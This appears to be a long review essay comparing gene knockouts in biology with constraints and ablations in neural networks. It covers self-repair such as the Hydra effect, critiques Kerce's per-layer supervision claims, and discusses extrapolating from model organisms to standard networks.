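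A gene can be capable of replacing a lost gene's function without becoming more active after the loss. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* discusses two closely related zebrafish genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Fish without *smyd1b* develop muscle disease. Researchers could repair it by increasing *smyd1a* activity, but that activity did not rise on its own in the mutants. The review classes this as functional redundancy without genetic compensation.

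The repair is a rescue experiment, in which researchers put something back, usually the missing gene, to see whether the defect goes away. If restoring the gene cures the mutant, the gene's absence probably caused the defect.

### Neighbouring genes and background strains

Even when compensation isn't a problem, knockout mice and their normal siblings may differ in more than the target gene. The altered stem cells often come from one inbred strain, and breeding brings in DNA from another. Offspring that inherit the disabled gene usually also inherit the neighbouring stretch of chromosome from the stem-cell strain, while their normal siblings are more likely to have the other strain's version.

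In *Gene-targeting studies of mammalian behavior*, Gerlai (1996) asks whether the mutation or the background genotype is responsible for an observed change. Crusio (2004), in *Flanking gene and genetic background problems in genetically manipulated mice*, distinguishes two problems. Neighbouring genes can produce an effect that researchers attribute to the knockout, and the rest of the genome can strengthen or weaken the knockout's real effect. Silva (1997) recommends studying the same mutation in several backgrounds, which can also reveal functions of the gene that no single background would.

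Disabling a gene can also disturb its neighbours. *Know Your Neighbors* explains that researchers usually delete part of the gene and insert a drug-resistance marker in its place, which can change the activity of nearby genes. In *Different MRF4 Knockout Alleles Differentially Disrupt Myf-5 Expression*, three similarly designed knockouts of MRF4, a neighbour of Myf-5, ranged from fully viable to always lethal. The most severe one produced no Myf-5 RNA and resembled a Myf-5 knockout.

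The same problem had affected the double knockout of MyoD and Myf-5. The Institut Pasteur's *Stem Cells and Skeletar Muscle* (2004) announced that earlier methods of disabling Myf-5 had unexpectedly suppressed MRF4 as well, so the original experiment had in effect removed three genes. New double-mutant mice in which MRF4 still worked did form skeletal muscle. The conclusion that MyoD and Myf-5 can compensate for each other still held, but the belief that muscle requires one of them had been wrong for about ten years.

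Because of these failures, geneticists seldom trust a single mutant. Balciunas (2018), in *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?*, suggests confirming even a clear defect with an independently made mutation, because researchers who get the defect they hoped for may stop looking. Geneticists can also use a conditional knockout, which disables the gene only in a chosen tissue or from a chosen time. This lets the animal develop normally before the gene is disabled, though it may still compensate afterwards.

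### Constraints as knockouts, ablations as lesions

A constraint that holds throughout training resembles a gene knockout present in every cell from conception. The network never has the missing capability, and training can build a substitute. Ablating part of a finished network is more like an acute lesion or a knockdown, because the network has already developed with that part. Ablation is more abrupt than either, because the network's weights stay fixed and it can't learn to compensate.

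Concluding from a constrained network's good performance that standard networks leave the missing capability unused would be like treating MyoD as irrelevant to muscle.

Interpretability researchers are more likely to make a related mistake, because they usually study the parts that remain. A biologist who studied Myf-5 only in mice without MyoD would find it unusually active and solely responsible for work that two genes can do in an ordinary mouse. Those findings would be accurate for the mice studied but would misrepresent what Myf-5 normally does. A circuit in a constrained network could likewise be doing work that a standard network divides among several parts or does elsewhere. For example, the attention heads in Elhage and colleagues' transformers without MLP blocks may have had to do things that MLP blocks do in larger models.

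The other problems with knockouts also have counterparts in neural networks. Yildirim changed an optimiser setting along with the attention constraint, much as a knockout can accidentally bring in a neighbouring gene. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, width acts like a background strain, since the same attention setting could yield pizzas in a wide network and clocks in a narrow one. Silva's advice therefore applies here, and researchers should test a constraint at several widths and on several datasets.

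Some of the genetic remedies for compensation also apply to neural networks. The equivalent of a double knockout is to ablate the suspected substitute in the constrained network. If performance collapses there but barely changes after the same ablation in a standard network, the constrained network depends more on that part. Introducing a constraint partway through training would correspond to a conditional knockout, and lifting one would correspond to a rescue.

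### Self-repair after ablation

A network can appear to compensate for ablation even though its weights can't change. Wang and colleagues identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small that help the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" by copying the name "Mary". When they ablated these heads, other heads appeared to take over.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect and total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the most likely next token, with the rest of the network held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let every later layer respond.

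They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation could also disrupt later layers that depended on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, after they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed much more to the correct answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

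Late MLP blocks also contributed. In the intact model, they often lowered the score of the most likely token, but they lowered it less when an ablation had already reduced it. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. If a middle layer directly added 10 points to a token's score, ablating it would reduce the score by only about 3, and a researcher who relied on the ablation would greatly underestimate the layer's contribution.

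Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors backups. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it could still add to the effect in models that use it. Self-repair puzzled them because nobody ablates a network in ordinary use. They speculated that training occasionally breaks components, which would make backups useful, but they had no direct evidence.

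A simple equation from their paper shows why the cause is hard to identify. Let a component produce $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $f$ is the response of a later component. The later component could be a backup, which contributes nothing while $x = u$ and supplies $u$ when $x$ is missing. It could also be an eraser with $f = -x$, which cancels the first component whether or not anyone intervenes on it. Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but only the backup compensates for the missing $x$.

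Rushing and Nanda followed this up in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They attributed part of the effect to the rescaling step before the final scores, and part to neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single explanation.

### Opposition that was already there

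Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation, in which some components always oppose others and an ablation removes what they were opposing, without activating a backup. Earlier studies couldn't distinguish this from a backup because they compared only the intact network with the ablated one. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied a component's signal gradually.

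They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. If the core neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

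At a dose of $\lambda = 1$, the neuron keeps its normal value. At $\lambda = -1$, it takes the value it has for the opposite statement, and at $\lambda = 0$, it takes a neutral value halfway between these two values.

They then measured how much a later unit $r$, such as another neuron, supported the right answer at each dose. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then rise. For doses between $-1$ and $1$, they found something close to a straight line,

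$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

As an invented example, let $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. The unit contributes $-1.5$ in the intact network, which counts against the right answer, and $0.5$ at $\lambda = 0$. Its relationship to the core is the same in both cases, but someone who saw only these two values might think the unit had taken over from the core.

Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. Lines fitted at three doses explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation in the results at two other doses, depending on the model. The slopes tended to be steeper for units whose input weights aligned with the core's output, and one can calculate this alignment without running the network.

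Their formula shows that ordinary ablation is less neutral than it looks. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. For the true statement, setting the activation to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -4$, which moves it far past its value on the false statement. For the false statement, it corresponds to $\lambda = 4$, which exaggerates the signal the ablation was meant to remove.

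The evidence is good for this task but doesn't yet justify a single explanation of all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues tested four models on true-or-false judgements, choosing later units whose weights linked them to words about truth or falsity. They also tested GPT-2 Small on the name-copying task, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law, all as counterweights. They did not repeat McGrath and colleagues' experiment. Their test doses lay within the fitted range, so another smooth curve might fit equally well. The linear fit also fails beyond $\lambda = -1$.

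Independent evidence suggests that opposition is common in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, a layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the earlier layer's contribution, so an ablation that removes that contribution should also remove much of the reversal.

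This pattern comes from training. In the language model OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. But it can't explain every case of self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, the model family in which Wang and colleagues first reported backup heads.

Further training can also change self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed one head in a model during fine-tuning on the name-copying task, and found that self-repair for that head grew steadily until its behaviour shifted abruptly. The result concerns only one head, but it suggests that a network's capacity for self-repair is not fixed by its architecture.

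The muscle experiments fit this picture surprisingly well. Rudnicki and colleagues proposed that MyoD normally represses Myf-5, so the extra Myf-5 activity in the mutants would also be the release of an existing opposition. But the mice had to develop without MyoD, whereas Ahmad and colleagues could vary the signal in a finished network and trace how each unit responded. That makes compensation after ablation something researchers can measure and allow for. Compensation during training is harder to measure because it changes the weights themselves. (Kerce's per-layer supervision, which gives each layer its own training signal, is an attempt to stop networks from developing so much redundancy in the first place.)

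### Where the analogy breaks

Networks are much easier to experiment on than mice. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know a network's causal structure down to each parameter, can read all its variables at once and can intervene as often as they like. Researchers can also copy a network exactly, so they can compare an ablated network with its intact original, where a geneticist would compare a mutant with a sibling. If they set up the software and hardware to be deterministic, they can even retrain a standard network from the same seed and get the same weights. They can therefore mostly avoid the differences in background that trouble mouse geneticists.

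A bigger difference is that most constraints don't remove a part. Leaving out the MLP blocks comes close to a knockout, but uniform attention keeps every head and makes it weight all available positions equally. Forcing most weights to zero does remove connections, but training determines which ones. In such cases, researchers can't ask what a missing part ordinarily does, and there is no obvious single thing to put back. They have to ask instead about a form of computation, such as whether standard networks rely on attention that depends on the input.

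The analogy also understates how much a constraint can change a network. A knockout mouse develops under a genetic programme that evolved in animals with the gene, so it can compensate only with the backups that programme already contains. A constrained network inherits no such programme, and training adjusts all its weights under the constraint from the first step. In that respect it is closer to a species that evolved without the gene, and there is less reason to expect its remaining parts to keep the roles they have in standard networks.

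## Per-layer supervision and the claim of unmasked modularity

Kerce's claim that architectural interventions "can expose hidden modularity" depends on the Hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated component. If ordinary networks contain separate modules that these backups conceal, a training method that stops the backups from forming should make the modules visible. Kerce tested this by training two small transformers, one of them with a prediction loss at every layer. Ablating attention heads did more damage in the model with the per-layer loss.

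### The two networks

Both networks have six layers with six attention heads each, and both learned from grade-school teaching materials. Under per-layer supervision, a network converts its residual stream into scores for the next token after every layer instead of only the last, always with the same output matrix, and training penalises the errors at each one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(z^{(5)}, y) + 0.1\sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\frac{\ell+1}{6}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(z^{(\ell)}, y).$$

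Here $z^{(\ell)}$ holds the scores after layer $\ell$ (counting from 0), $y$ is the correct next token, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting text. The weights on the five added losses rise from about 0.017 to 0.083 and sum to 0.25, so the loss on the final prediction has four times their combined weight. The control network's loss has only the first term.

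The two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training objective. Strictly speaking, per-layer supervision is a training pressure and not an architectural constraint, although Kerce calls the key finding architectural. The inference from it still has the same form as one from an architectural constraint.

Both networks also have gated attention, in which a learned gate between 0 and 1 scales each head's output, and a frozen token stream. The residual stream is a sum, $x = x_t + x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ keeps each token's original vector at every layer, while the attention and MLP blocks both write to $x_e$. Kerce argues that freezing $x_t$ removes a channel in which the network could have kept backups. In the equations of the paper's appendix, however, every block reads only the sum of the two streams. Leaving out normalisation and the order of the blocks, this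 gives

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(0)} + x_e^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}(x^{(\ell)}) + \text{MLP}(x^{(\ell)}) = x^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}(x^{(\ell)}) + \text{MLP}(x^{(\ell)}),$$

which is how an ordinary residual stream behaves. Unless the code differs from these equations, freezing the token stream changes only the bookkeeping and can't have suppressed any backups. This makes the control a better stand-in for a standard network, since the gates are then its main peculiarity.

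To look for modules, Kerce set the output of selected heads to zero and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer on three tasks. Two "entity" heads attend to mentions of people and things, and two "anchor" heads attend to syntactic landmarks. All four are in the last layer. The capitalisation task requires the network to keep a capital letter established by the context, and the gender task requires it to match a pronoun to a gendered antecedent. The third task uses Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles that require knowledge of the world.

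| Task | Cases | Heads ablated | Supervised network | Control network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% |

The effects on individual Winograd cases had a standard deviation of 6.32 per cent in the supervised network and 0.63 per cent in the control. Kerce interprets the control's narrow spread as a sign of compensation and the supervised network's wide spread as a sign of unmasked modularity.

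### A result that both explanations predict

Ablation would do more damage in the supervised network if both networks contained the same modules and the extra losses only removed the backups, or if the extra losses had created the modules. The result is about equally likely in either case, so we can't use it to tell which happened.

Kerce makes both claims, writing in the discussion that training objectives "can expose modular structure" but also that the paper's measurements "reveal structure that per-layer supervision creates". The second claim is safer because it is about what training did to the supervised network. It is also enough for anyone who wants a network they can control. When Kerce scaled the entity heads' attention from zero to 1.5 times its normal strength, capitalisation changed smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. Being able to adjust the network's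 behaviour this way would be useful even if no other network had such heads.

The extra losses train the early layers to predict the next token by themselves, which might create modules by leaving the last layer to specialise in corrections that need more context, such as capital letters. This is a guess, but Kerce did find that predictions settled earlier under supervision. In the supervised network, 26 per cent of predictions had settled by the first two layers, compared with 5 per cent in the control.

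The control's predictions settle at later layers, which Kerce takes as a sign that it spreads computation redundantly across layers. A simpler explanation is that the control wasn't trained to make its middle layers readable through the output matrix. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this from models with 1.3 billion parameters. In a normally trained model, predictions read from the intermediate layers through the final output matrix matched the final prediction only 16 to 51 per cent of the time. In a model split into modules that each had a prediction loss, the modules' predictions matched the final one 71 to 75 per cent of the time. The modular model also blocked gradients between modules and had a small trained network before each readout, so these figures don't carry over directly to Kerce's networks. But they suggest that early predictions result largely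 from training layers to make them.

### How solid the effects are

Kerce compares one network of each kind, so any difference between them could partly reflect the random seed. The test sets are also small. On the Winograd schemas, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean effect runs from −0.38 to 3.12 per cent in the supervised network and from −0.12 to 0.23 per cent in the control. The claim that effects were up to 23 times larger comes from dividing the first mean by the second, but that ratio means little because both intervals include zero.

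Kerce reports the capitalisation result inconsistently. The table of results gives −11.4 and −2.1 per cent, but a heatmap in the same paper gives −2.7 and −0.7 per cent for the same heads and task. The gender and Winograd figures agree between the two. Kerce describes the 11.4 per cent as a loss of accuracy, but with eight cases accuracy can change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so it must be something else, perhaps a relative change. The effect is larger in the supervised network in both sets of figures, by a factor of 5.4 in the table and 3.9 in the heatmap.

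The heatmap also shows the effect of ablating the entity heads on the gender task, which the table leaves out. Performance changed by −3.3 per cent in the control and −0.2 per cent in the supervised network. The largest effect in the heatmap is therefore in the control, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the control absorbs damage. Kerce explains it as a sign of entangled processing. But if a large effect indicates modularity in the supervised network and entanglement in the control, effect size can't distinguish the two.

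The difference in spread on the Winograd schemas is more substantial, because a tenfold difference over 50 cases is unlikely to come from the choice of cases. It could still arise simply because the control started with lower probabilities. If the control gave the right answer a probability of 1 per cent, ablation couldn't lower it by more than one percentage point. Kerce doesn't report the starting probabilities.

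### Whether the control was compensating

The argument also assumes that the control's heads were important and that another part of the model compensated when Kerce removed them. But the ablated heads are in the last layer, followed only by that layer's MLP block and the final rescaling step, so no later attention head could have compensated.

Rescaling can compensate to some extent. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives a formula for a head with nothing after it except the final rescaling. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes of the residual stream before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then the correct token's score changes by

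$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. For example, if the token's score is 10, the head directly contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets over a third of the loss. Setting a head to zero, as Kerce did, can change the scale a lot, and doing so to one of the heads that Rushing and Nanda examined sometimes raised the correct token's score. A difference between Kerce's two networks could therefore come partly from how large the heads' outputs are.

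Compensation is also a poor explanation for a tight cluster around zero. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied greatly from token to token, sometimes restoring far less than the head had contributed and sometimes more. If the control's entity heads had mattered and later parts had compensated for them, their effects would probably have been scattered. Heads that do very little on this task would be expected to produce a tight cluster. Measuring their direct effect in the intact network would help settle this, because if they contribute almost nothing there, later parts have almost nothing to compensate for.

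### Comparing heads by position

The heads ablated in the control may have had little effect because they were the wrong ones. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, along with their matrices, doesn't change what the network computes. Their order is therefore arbitrary, and head 4 in one network has no particular connection to head 4 in another. Kerce nevertheless ablated heads 4 and 5 of the last layer as the "entity" heads in both networks, and doesn't report a separate search for such heads in the control.

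If the control had its own pair of entity heads at random positions in that layer, ablating heads 4 and 5 would remove exactly that pair in one of the 15 possible cases and miss both members in six. Starting both networks from the same random weights might improve these odds, but Kerce doesn't say whether they started that way. Random placement could also explain the −3.3 per cent, because the control's heads 4 and 5 may happen to specialise in gender, which would look like entangled processing.

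A fairer comparison would match heads by what they do. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran 100 prompts through separately trained networks and recorded each head's attention from every token to every other. They matched each head in one network to the head with the most similar pattern in the same layer of another, then averaged the similarity over many retrained copies. In an eight-layer network, the average was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. When they allowed matches in any layer, most heads still matched one at a similar depth, though middle-layer heads often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

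The best match can thus still be loose, and two heads with similar attention patterns don't necessarily write the same information. But Bali and colleagues' method at least allows a head's counterpart to be somewhere else. If the control's entity heads were elsewhere and ablating them had a large effect, Kerce's main contrast would disappear.

### The late-fusion network

A related paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), shows how much matching by position can mislead. It compares a standard transformer with a "late-fusion" network, which keeps a frozen token stream separate from a context stream until the final output. Kerce and Fox tested the attention heads on pronouns, such as "it" in "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." A head's score is the share of cases in which it attends most strongly to the correct antecedent.

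| | Late-fusion network | Standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 18.5 million | 22.2 million |
| Validation loss | 1.906 | 1.811 |
| Score of head 3 in layer 4 | 48.3% | 6.9% |
| Best score of any head | 48.3% (layer 4, head 3) | 46.9% (layer 1, head 5) |
| Heads scoring above 30% | 12 | 7 |

The late-fusion network's best head is 1.4 points more accurate than a head in layer 1 of the standard network, a difference of less than half of one of the 29 test cases. In Kerce and Fox's main table, it looks seven times as accurate as the standard head beside it, because the table pairs the late-fusion network's five best heads with the heads in the same positions of the standard network.

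Kerce and Fox report the standard network's best head but base their argument on where the specialized heads are. The late-fusion network's five strongest heads are all in layers 3 and 4, so they argue that an analyst can look there directly, whereas finding the standard network's specialists means searching all 36 heads. But finding the late-fusion network's specialists also required scoring its heads. Knowing their location would save effort only if it stayed the same in new training runs, which Kerce and Fox don't test. Measured by number of heads, the standard network is the more concentrated of the two.

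They make a similar comparison between layers. One of their measures is how much a head's attention to a word changes when the word moves to a different place in the sentence. In the last layer, the highest value is 0.276 in the late-fusion network and 0.058 in the standard one, which they describe as a fivefold difference. But the standard network has a head with a value of 0.19 in layer 1, so the highest values across the whole networks differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

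Some of the differences follow from the design. In the late-fusion network, attention takes its values from the frozen token stream, which is a real restriction, unlike the freezing in Kerce's equations. The original token vectors are therefore intact in the last layer whatever the network learns. A head that brings information about "key" to the word "it" has to attend to "key" itself. In a standard network, an earlier layer may have copied that information to another word, and a later head can get it from there. Kerce and Fox's score would not count this, so it may underrate the standard network even if both networks resolve pronouns equally well. The design does not determine which layers the specialists end up in, so their placement is a finding about training.

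The late-fusion network also restricts exchange between heads, so the frozen stream isn't the only difference between the two networks. Kerce and Fox trained another network with a frozen stream and ordinary exchange between heads. Its loss was only 1.6 per cent above the standard network's, and they say it developed no specialisation. If so, the frozen stream alone doesn't produce the specialists.

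Their ablations don't clearly show separate modules either. They switched off the seven heads most sensitive to word position and tested whether the network still attended more to a suitable tool than to a container. They measured the damage with Cohen's $d$, the change in the average divided by the spread of the scores. The late-fusion network scored −0.158, which they contrast with −0.672 for "entangled baselines". But the −0.672 comes from an even more constrained network with 13.4 million parameters, and the standard network scored −0.298. The late-fusion network's preference for tools also fell by 86 per cent, from 0.0058 to 0.0008, while the more constrained network's fell by 66 per cent. Head 3 in layer 4, their best example of a head that tracks meaning regardless of position, has a position score of 0.23, well above their threshold of 0.075, so it was among the seven heads they switched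 off.

### Ablating the backups as well

A joint ablation in the control network could separate exposure from manufacture. It is the counterpart of the double knockout that removed both MyoD and Myf-5. Researchers would first use attention patterns and direct effects to find the control's own capitalisation heads, $A$, and the heads suspected of backing them up, $B$. They would then ablate $A$, $B$ and both together. If $D$ is the drop in the correct answer's score relative to its closest rival, the quantity of interest is

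$$I = D(A \cup B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

If one set can back up the other, $I$ is positive, because removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. If the two sets contribute independently, $I$ is near zero. If they are necessary steps in the same computation, $I$ is negative, because removing either one already stops it.

| Ablated in the control | If the modules were hidden | If supervision created them |
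|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | Little damage | Little damage |
| $B$ alone | Little damage | Little damage |
| $A$ and $B$ | Large damage to capitalisation, little to gender | Roughly the sum of the separate effects, or similar damage to both tasks |

Kerce's experiment corresponds at best to the first row, where the predictions are the same. They differ in the last row. Large damage that affects every task equally would show redundancy without modularity, so the test has to include tasks that the supposed module doesn't serve.

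The measured damage also depends on whether researchers ablate heads one at a time or as a group. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images, and ablated heads that favour the model's priors over what the image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5 per cent of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were ablated together did not change when any single head was ablated. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect.

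Simple addition could produce this result, even though it looks like compensation. Suppose an answer leads its rival by 3 points and two heads each add 2 points to that lead. If one head is removed, the answer still leads by 1. Removing both leaves it behind by 1, so the model changes its answer, although neither head responded to the loss of the other. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports that single ablations lowered the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so at least part of the effect was probably additive. Defining $D$ by scores instead of changed answers or probabilities avoids this confusion.

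The test also needs random controls, because removing enough heads will impair almost any behaviour. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares ablations of related groups of heads with ablations of random groups. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers eliminated 97.1 per cent of the model's gain from seeing repeated text, and removing random groups matched only for size eliminated 63.5 per cent. Without these controls, a researcher could easily mistake general fragility for evidence of a module.

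Kerce's networks each have 36 heads, which form only 630 pairs, so someone could search exhaustively by ablating every pair in both networks. With eight capitalisation cases, though, some pairs would look important by chance. The search should use one set of cases, and the final test should use a separate, much larger set.

If the test were repeated over several seeds and joint ablation revealed a capitalisation module in only some control networks, per-layer supervision would have selected one of the solutions that ordinary training already reaches. If joint ablation revealed no such module in any of them, that would be good evidence that per-layer supervision manufactured the module, provided the search was wide enough to include backups spread over many heads.

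## The model-organism analogy and the step to standard networks

Ablating every pair of heads is practical in Kerce's networks, which have 36 heads each. The largest model Olsson and colleagues studied has 1,600 heads, or nearly 1.3 million pairs. Researchers who want to understand large models therefore often study a smaller or more constrained network and extrapolate from it, as biologists extrapolate from mice to people. But biologists can expect mice and people to be alike because they share an ancestor, and that reason doesn't apply to neural networks.

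### Why biologists extrapolate between species

A model organism is a species, such as the mouse or the fruit fly, that biologists study intensively because they expect the findings to apply to other species. (AI safety researchers also use the term for a network that they train to have a fault, such as deceiving its users, in order to study that fault.) Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish a model's representational target, the phenomenon under study, from its representational scope, the range of organisms to which researchers extend the results. When Marcello Malpighi examined frogs' lungs in the late 1600s, for example, the target was respiration and the scope included mammals.

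The main justification for this is shared descent. Related species inherit genes from a common ancestor, and evolution often conserves the genes behind basic processes, so a process in one species may well work the same way in another. Biologists can look for the conserved parts, and have found relatives of BRCA1, a gene associated with human breast cancer, in the mouse and the nematode worm *C. elegans*.

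Relatedness is only a rough guide, though. Ankeny and Leonelli point out that many model organisms have turned out to be taxonomic outliers. Fruit flies and *C. elegans* are highly specialised, and their genes often differ greatly from the corresponding mammalian genes. Biologists chose such species largely because they are small, cheap and quick to breed, in some cases before anyone knew how much genetic material different species share.

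Researchers sometimes choose an organism only because one of its features is unusually easy to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) calls these "Krogh organisms", after August Krogh, a physiologist who recommended choosing animals this way. Squid, for instance, have a nerve fibre so large that it made certain electrical experiments much easier. Krogh organisms usually don't support broad generalisations. The encyclopedia cites Hardalupas (2021), who argues that neural networks used to study cognition are Krogh organisms because there is no principled way to say which animals they represent.

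A constrained network also resembles a Krogh organism. Researchers choose it because it is easy to interpret. That is a good reason to study it, but it is not evidence that standard networks work the same way.

### Similar functions and different mechanisms

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, accept that animals are a good source of hypotheses about people, but they doubt that animals are suitable for testing those hypotheses. They argue that a test requires three things:

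- The model and its target share certain causal properties.
- Those properties are causally connected to the one that researchers want to extrapolate.
- The model and target have no causally relevant differences.

The third condition often fails. Rats, pigs and people can all make phenol, a toxic compound, easier to excrete by attaching another molecule to it. People attach sulphate to about 80 per cent of it and glucuronic acid to 12 per cent. The shares in rats are 45 and 40 per cent, while pigs use glucuronic acid for about 95 per cent. LaFollette and Shanks use the term "modeller's functional fallacy" for the assumption that two species with the same function also share a mechanism. Close relatives can differ too. In tests of whether substances cause cancer, rats and mice gave the same result for only 70 per cent of them.

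*Evaluating animal models* rejects LaFollette and Shanks's division of models into two kinds, but agrees that their concern about extrapolation still stands. The concern also applies to networks, since the clock and pizza networks answered every held-out question correctly but used different methods.

### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses when findings can be extrapolated from a model to its target. The simplest policy, which he calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy, oddly, makes extrapolation easier to justify for people who know very little about the model and the target, because they know of few differences between them.

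Researchers could instead demand evidence that the model and target share the relevant mechanism. But they use a model because they can't study the target fully. If they know enough about the target to show that the mechanisms match, they no longer seem to need the model. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Interpretability researchers face it whenever they build a constrained network because standard ones are too hard to read. To show that the constrained network is relevant, they seem to need to read a standard one.

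Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps of a process in the model, then compare the model with the target at the steps where the two are most likely to differ in ways that matter. Comparing one late step can replace comparing several earlier ones if any important earlier difference would show up there.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. These cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. In people, exposure was correlated with cancer, but a randomised trial would have been unethical. To find out which rodent was the better guide, researchers compared parts of the process:

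1. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, though faster in mice.
2. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not.
3. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison bound to DNA and the cells developed a characteristic mutation. Human cells in the laboratory developed the same kind of mutation.

The rat was therefore the better model, and nobody had to follow the whole process in a living person. The human cells also had more of this DNA binding than the rat cells, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower bound on the effect in people. Trott notes that this comparison is imperfect because the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were not.

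LaFollette and Shanks's third condition therefore seems too strict. Rats and people differed in a causally relevant way, but rats were still informative because researchers knew the direction of the difference. *Models and mechanisms*, which also defends comparative process tracing, holds that any account of extrapolation must explain how extrapolation can work despite such differences.

### What networks have instead of ancestry

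Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor, because each starts from its own random weights. (Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are an exception.) They may share training data, an objective, such as predicting the next token, and an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Any resemblance between them is therefore more like convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits under similar pressures.

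Convergence is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than descent is, because pressure to solve the same problem can produce different solutions. LaFollette and Shanks give the example of lungs. Air flows one way through a bird's lungs and in and out of a mammal's, but both fully saturate the blood with oxygen. Similarly, a loss based on predictions doesn't distinguish between two mechanisms that make the same predictions. A constraint changes the architecture, which partly determines which mechanism training produces.

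The encyclopedia also describes Levy and Currie's view that model organisms are specimens, or samples from a larger population. A standard network retrained with a new seed fits this description, but a constrained network comes from a different population. Training more constrained networks therefore improves the evidence only about constrained networks.

The shared causes do support some predictions. Phrases recur in ordinary text, so finding earlier occurrences of the current token can help any network predict the next one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, recommends looking for mechanisms of this kind, which are simple operations on tokens with an obvious use in the training task. They are better candidates than mechanisms defined by abstract human concepts.

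### Do different networks learn the same circuits?

A popular conjecture, often called universality, is that separately trained networks learn the same circuit motifs (small patterns of computation). Trott distinguishes five ways this could be true. Components in two networks might do the same job (functional correspondence), sit at similar depths (positional), emerge at a similar stage of training (developmental), have similar connections to other components (relational), or occupy similar regions of weight space (configurational).

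To test two of these, Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of language models with several released training runs. The test covered nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and 16 points in training. For a text of $n$ tokens, a head's score was

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to the one before it.

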